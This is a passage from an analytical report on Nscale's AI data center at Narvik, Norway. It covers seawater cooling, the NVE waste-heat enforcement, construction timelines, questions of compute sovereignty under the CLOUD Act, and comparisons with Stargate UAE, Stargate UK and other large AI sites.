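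A Norconsult illustration, which is not the final design, shows water entering the data center at 12°C and leaving at 40°C. Each kilogram of water would then carry away about 117 kilojoules, so removing 230 MW of heat would take about 2 cubic meters of water per second. A pipe 1.3 meters wide can carry that flow at a moderate 1.5 meters per second, which suggests that Nscale is sizing the system for the whole campus.

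Seawater would do much of the cooling that large fans would otherwise do, and Nscale says this could cut power use considerably (Seglsten, 2026, *Nscale vil kjøle ned datasenteret i Narvik med sjøvann*). Narvik's politicians agreed to a study, but Nscale must document the effects of warmer water on marine life and replace a play and recreation area in the woods if the work damages it (Digi.no, *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik*).

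Norconsult expects the municipality to adopt the plan in summer 2027 at the earliest, and the pipes can only be laid after that. The first buildings are due the same year, so they will probably need fans or some other temporary cooling.

The promised reuse of waste heat is further off. Norconsult splits the project into two steps, first cooling the data center and then distributing the heat. Its ideas for the second step include a heated saltwater pool, fish farming and supplying a future industrial area at Lallasletta, but it has not settled on any. Water at 40°C is too cool for most heavy industry, though it could warm fish tanks or feed a heat pump. NVE has said Nscale needs no energy license for the cooling step if it owns the pipes and uses them only for itself. Selling heat to others could require a district-heating license.

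Norwegian law requires anyone building a data center larger than 2 MW to analyze possible uses for its waste heat and get the analysis approved before construction starts. On 29 September 2026, NVE announced that Nscale had started building without submitting this analysis. NVE director Inga Nordberg called this serious and a breach of the Energy Act. NVE had already raised the matter that summer, and it now ordered Nscale to deliver the analysis by 15 November or risk a coercive fine. The news agency NTB tried to reach Nscale for its report, which Teknisk Ukeblad published as *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026). Nscale appears not to have replied publicly since then, and there appears to have been no announcement of a fine or a settlement.

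A fine would probably matter little to a project this expensive. The missing analysis is a bigger problem for the promise to reuse waste heat, because connections for outside users are easiest to plan before the buildings and pipes are in place.

### Construction

The contractor Hent is putting up the buildings. Its first order was for one 25 MW building, and by September 2026 it had orders for two more with a combined 75 MW. Hent plans to finish all three in 2027. Photographs from October show the site still under construction.

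Nscale will therefore fall far short of the July 2025 target of 100,000 GPUs at Narvik by the end of 2026. How many GPUs the three buildings can hold depends on what the 100 MW covers. If it includes cooling and everything else, they can hold about 43,000 GPUs at the original plan's power per GPU, too few for Microsoft's first contract. If it covers only the computing equipment, the 52,000 GB300s in that contract would have 1.9 kilowatts each, about what each needs. The second reading also fits Nscale's loan, which seems to divide the campus into two halves of 115 MW, each with 100 MW for computers and 15 MW for everything else. In either case, Hent's contracts cover no more than half of the original 230 MW plan.

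Finished buildings also do not produce revenue immediately. Engineers first test the parts, then the connected systems, and finally the whole site under full load. Hamar estimates that this process, called commissioning, normally takes six to twelve months. Some of it can overlap with construction. A building that Hent completes late in 2027 might still not earn a full month of rent until 2028.

Glomfjord is some evidence of how well Nscale keeps to a schedule. The company admitted to the broadcaster NRK that the site was four months late, while other reports put the delay at six months. Besides the leaks, Osgjerd and Strøm (2026), in *Spår børskrasj for KI-sentre som bygges på gigantgjeld*, cite technical problems and a fire. One troubled project does not establish a pattern, and Nscale may have learned from it. But Narvik's first three buildings alone have more than three times Glomfjord's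 planned capacity.

Norwegian coverage has been slow to reflect the change of customer. Teknisk Ukeblad's September report on the NVE warning still described the site as a data center for OpenAI. By November, Digi.no was naming Microsoft, Nvidia and Aker as Nscale's partners there.

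## Sovereign compute and OpenAI's other international sites

### Who controls the Narvik site

Whether the Narvik site provides sovereign compute depends on what counts as control. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers at Oxford and Aalto University in Finland, try to measure control by asking how much AI computing a country has on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centers, and which supply the chips. At Narvik, it also matters who rents the machines and whose laws apply to the data on them.

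| Kind of control | Who has it at Narvik | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Norway | Granting or refusing permits and power, inspecting the site |
| Ownership | Nscale (British) | Choosing customers, expanding or selling |
| Daily operation | Nscale with Nordkraft (Norwegian) | Running the facilities |
| Chips | Nvidia (American) | Supplying new chips and software updates |
| Use | Microsoft (American) | Deciding who uses the GPUs, and for what |
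| Law over data | Norway, and the United States through Microsoft | Protecting data or ordering its disclosure |

Norway has real control over the territory, as the regulator's order on waste heat and Statnett's pause on grid reservations show. The government can mostly use that control to stop things, for example by cutting off a data center's electricity, but it doesn't let the government run its own computing there.

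Ownership is mainly British. According to Rijo, the parent company, Nscale Limited, is incorporated in England and Wales and will remain so after its planned listing in New York. Nvidia alone will hold a class of non-voting shares, so its influence comes from its chips and money. Aker, a Norwegian private-sector company, is a minority shareholder. Norway's state export-credit agency, Eksfin, is only a lender, and lenders normally have little say unless the borrower breaks the loan terms.

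Norway fails the chip test, as nearly every country does. The United States can restrict exports of Nvidia's chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports to most countries, including Portugal, where Nscale also supplies Microsoft. Norway was one of 18 allies exempted. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, days before companies had to comply.

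Control over how the compute is used is probably the most important day-to-day test of sovereignty, and Microsoft has nearly all of that control. Its two orders may take most of the campus's power, leaving little for the Norwegian start-ups and researchers who were promised priority access.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty as operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them within local limits. Nordkraft's joint venture with Nscale may give Norwegians some of that control over the buildings, but it gives them no say over which models run inside. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence with foreign providers", and Narvik is close to the latter.

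### The CLOUD Act

The main legal objection to calling Narvik sovereign is based on the US Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. The act grew out of a dispute that began in 2013, when American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, requiring providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

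American officials still need a warrant or another order under US law to obtain data from European servers. A provider can ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but the act's procedure for this covers only countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain has. In other cases, a judge may weigh the conflict under older and vaguer principles.

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, applies in Norway because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends much EU law to three countries outside the Union. Under the GDPR, a foreign court order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad unless an international agreement supports it. Microsoft could therefore receive an American order that it cannot obey without breaking the law in Norway.

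How often this happens is disputed, but Microsoft has admitted that it cannot rule this out. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, but added that it had never happened.

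Encryption reduces the risk. If a customer encrypts its files and keeps the only key, Microsoft can hand over only unreadable data. This works well for storage but less well for AI, because a GPU normally has to process data in readable form. Some newer chips partly solve this by keeping data encrypted in memory while they work on it, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker.

The act may also apply to Nscale. It is a British company, but it is building data centers in Texas and West Virginia, and American courts can claim jurisdiction over foreign companies that do enough business in the United States. Nscale probably has less to disclose, since a company that rents out GPUs may have no access to what its customer runs on them.

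Norway's position is common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) looks at 775 data center projects outside the United States and estimates that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. It classifies projects by the operator's nationality, so it would presumably count Narvik as British even though the tenant is American. American law may therefore reach further than the estimate suggests.

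### Is local capacity worth having anyway?

Supporters can point to benefits that don't depend on who controls the data center. Jan Jahren, the chief executive of Sentia, which owns the contractor building the site, told Fenstad that the project brings jobs, skills and work for suppliers around Narvik. Sentia profits from the contract, but the project does create construction work. A foreign-owned car factory would bring the same benefits, so they are an argument for investment rather than for sovereignty.

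A better argument is that a country cannot control computing capacity that does not exist. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes this point, but also warns that the location of data can overstate a country's control. Having the buildings on its soil gives Norway bargaining power that it would not have over GPUs in Texas. It can attach conditions to the next permit, and in a serious crisis it could try to take over the site.

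Critics argue that "sovereign" is mainly a sales pitch. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth Making in the AI Race* describes large technology companies as selling "sovereignty as a service", and quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying, "Every country needs sovereign AI." Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, which surveys products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, is less critical. It finds that the products do offer more domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often "reconfigure" a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

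Whether Narvik offers enough sovereignty depends on the user. A Norwegian company that only needs its data to stay in the EEA could use Narvik through Microsoft without difficulty, but that arrangement would not suit a ministry that wants its files beyond the reach of American courts.

The EU is starting to write this distinction into law. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter rules on European ownership and location for more sensitive infrastructure. It aims to keep non-EU providers from running cloud services for sensitive work. Narvik looks like a poor fit for the strict tiers because it has a British owner and an American tenant. How the Act would apply to Norway is less clear, because EU laws of this kind bind Norway only after the EEA countries adopt them.

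### Stargate UAE and Stargate UK

OpenAI's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Britain split control differently.

| | Narvik | Stargate UAE | Stargate UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned size | 230 MW | 1,000 MW, within a 5,000 MW plan | 8,000 GPUs, perhaps 31,000 later |
| Owner or lead developer | Nscale | G42, an Emirati AI company | Nscale |
| Main customer | Microsoft, originally to be OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
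| Power | Hydropower from the grid | Nuclear, solar and gas | British grid |
| Government role | Permits and a state-backed loan | Deal between governments; senior official controls G42 | Political support |
| December 2026 | Under construction, first buildings due in 2027 | First 200 MW due by the end of the year | Paused since April |

Nscale, OpenAI and Nvidia announced Stargate UK in September 2025, with a focus on "sovereign workloads". The project is separate from Nscale's Loughton site, which Microsoft left in October 2026. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Nscale still intends to build at Loughton. For Stargate UK, OpenAI had said only that it would explore taking up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026. At the original Narvik plan's ratio of 2.3 kW per GPU, 8,000 GPUs would need about 18 MW, and the possible 31,000 would need about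 71 MW.

OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation. British companies pay some of the highest electricity prices in Europe, partly because gas plants often set the wholesale price. But electricity is a fairly small part of what a GPU costs. If British power cost €100 per MWh more than power in northern Norway, running a GPU for an hour would cost about $0.26 more, or about a tenth of the $2.70 an hour that Microsoft appears to be paying at Narvik.

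An extra 10% could wipe out a thin profit margin, but it would hardly stop a customer who badly needed the GPUs. Regulation is harder to assess, since it could refer to planning, grid connections or Britain's long argument over training AI on copyrighted work. My guess is that the pause also reflected how little OpenAI had promised, since it could withdraw at almost no cost. That same month Microsoft took the Narvik capacity once meant for OpenAI, so OpenAI lost or shelved both of its announced European Stargate sites within weeks. The British project does not appear to have restarted since.

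**Stargate UAE.** The Emirati project has had far more government support. The U.S. and Emirati presidents attended its unveiling in May 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presented it as part of a new technology framework between the two governments. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, which makes this the most sovereign of OpenAI's three sites by the ownership test.

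It also came with the most demanding American conditions. According to the Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for Nvidia chips and other technology. The chips also need export licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. At Narvik's ratio of power to chips, that many would use about 80 MW, so even the first 200 MW would need more licenses, or chips that American companies brought in under their own licenses.

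As far as is publicly known, Norway accepted no comparable conditions for Narvik. The Emirates own more of their site but had to give up more control over their foreign policy to equip it, which suggests that sovereignty depends on more than ownership.

War has since changed the Emirati plan. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. In September, Reuters's sources said officials now expected to spread the 5,000 MW across the country instead of building one campus, and were considering air defenses and underground halls. The first 1,000 MW, priced at $30 billion, was expected to go ahead at its current site with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

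The newest report on its status is weak evidence but consistent with this. *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country Forecast* (2026), a press release that IT Business Net published on 17 November, described the first 200 MW as "supposed to be live this year", which suggests that they were not yet running. OpenAI has nevertheless become more involved in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports new agreements there and talks with regional funds about joining a financing round of $20–30 billion.

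Electricity may limit the later phases. The full UAE campus could use as much as a quarter of the country's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The planned Narvik campus would use a little over 1% of Norway's demand.

### Where the largest AI sites are

AI computing is concentrated in a few countries. Hawkins and colleagues studied nine public cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. IT Pro's *So much for data sovereignty*, which appears to describe the same study, reports 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centers. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, and only 24 countries had chips suited to training AI. In an earlier census, the same researchers called the best-equipped countries the "Compute North" and those equipped mainly to run finished models the "Compute South".

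Narvik clearly belongs in the North by type of chip. But counting regions ignores their size, so one with a few hundred GPUs counts the same as one with a million.

The directory of large AI data centers kept by Epoch AI, a research institute, is a better source for size. It converts chips into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects about 5.1 million H100-equivalents at that site by the end of 2028. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them; OpenAI often rents computing capacity even in the United States.

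If a GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100s and a Rubin GPU between five and nine, depending on the kind of calculation, Microsoft's two orders for Narvik come to roughly 280,000–400,000 H100-equivalents, or 5–8% of the New Mexico site's total.

Nscale's largest project is also in the United States. In March 2026, Nscale (2026) agreed to buy the Monarch campus in West Virginia, where it says on-site power plants could eventually supply 8,000 MW or more. In August, Anthropic agreed to rent 460 MW there for six years, according to *Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale* (Kobie, 2026). That is twice the planned capacity of the Narvik campus.

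The Anthropic contract is also worth more per megawatt. At the contract's maximum value of $44.6 billion, Anthropic would pay about $16 million a year for each megawatt, against $10–11 million for Microsoft's first contract at Narvik. The higher price helps explain why Nscale has shifted its attention to the United States, but it doesn't show that Nscale got a better deal, because the two figures may not measure power in the same way and newer chips do more work per megawatt.

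Sævold (2026) reports in *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd* that Monarch will run on gas and is scheduled to start in late 2027. Generating its own electricity lets Nscale avoid the kind of grid queue that holds it back in Norway. However, 460 MW of gas power running all year would emit about 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming 0.4 tonnes per MWh, a typical figure for an efficient gas plant.

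Monarch is still largely a plan, though. Rijo notes that Nscale had no committed financing for the Anthropic agreements when it filed to go public. DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* reports that the two companies are nonetheless discussing another contract of the same size.

Narvik may not be Microsoft's largest site with Nscale in Europe. At Sines, on the Portuguese coast, Microsoft has ordered more than 66,000 Rubin GPUs for delivery from late 2027, on top of 12,600 GPUs of the previous generation, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $790M Financing for Microsoft-Backed Norway AI Campus* (2026). Sines would have about 79,000 GPUs in total, close to Narvik's 82,000, but far more of them would be Rubins. On the same rough conversion, Sines would have 360,000–630,000 H100-equivalents, probably more than Narvik. Portugal is also in the EU, which may help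 Microsoft with customers who care about that.

### Training models or serving users

A data center can train new models or run finished ones for users, which is called inference. Training a frontier model has usually meant connecting a very large number of GPUs so tightly that they work as one machine. Inference splits easily into many small jobs, so it can run almost anywhere.

Narvik will probably do mostly inference. Microsoft has said its expansion there is for customers across Europe, and nobody has announced a training project for the site. The distance to those customers adds little delay. Light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal could cover the 2,100 kilometers from Narvik to Frankfurt and back in 21 milliseconds. Real cables take a longer route, but even twice that time is short compared with the seconds a model often needs to write an answer.

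Narvik's size also makes it an unlikely site for the leading labs' biggest training runs. It could certainly train a capable model, and it would have been enormous in 2024, when xAI's Memphis cluster of 100,000 H100s was among the largest in the world. But by the time Narvik is running, the leading labs should have sites several times larger. Its GPUs would also come from two generations, which are awkward to combine in a single job because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones.

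However, the distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of how labs train models, the model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. The attempts are inference, and a lab can spread them over distant sites more easily than the rest of training. Microsoft or one of its customers could therefore use Narvik for part of a frontier training run, perhaps at night when European demand is low.

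The network inside the buildings would indicate better than the number of GPUs whether the site is meant for training models or for inference (answering users' questions). A single fast network joining all 52,000 GB300s would be expensive to build just for inference, which would run well on several separate clusters. Nscale does not appear to have published which it is building.
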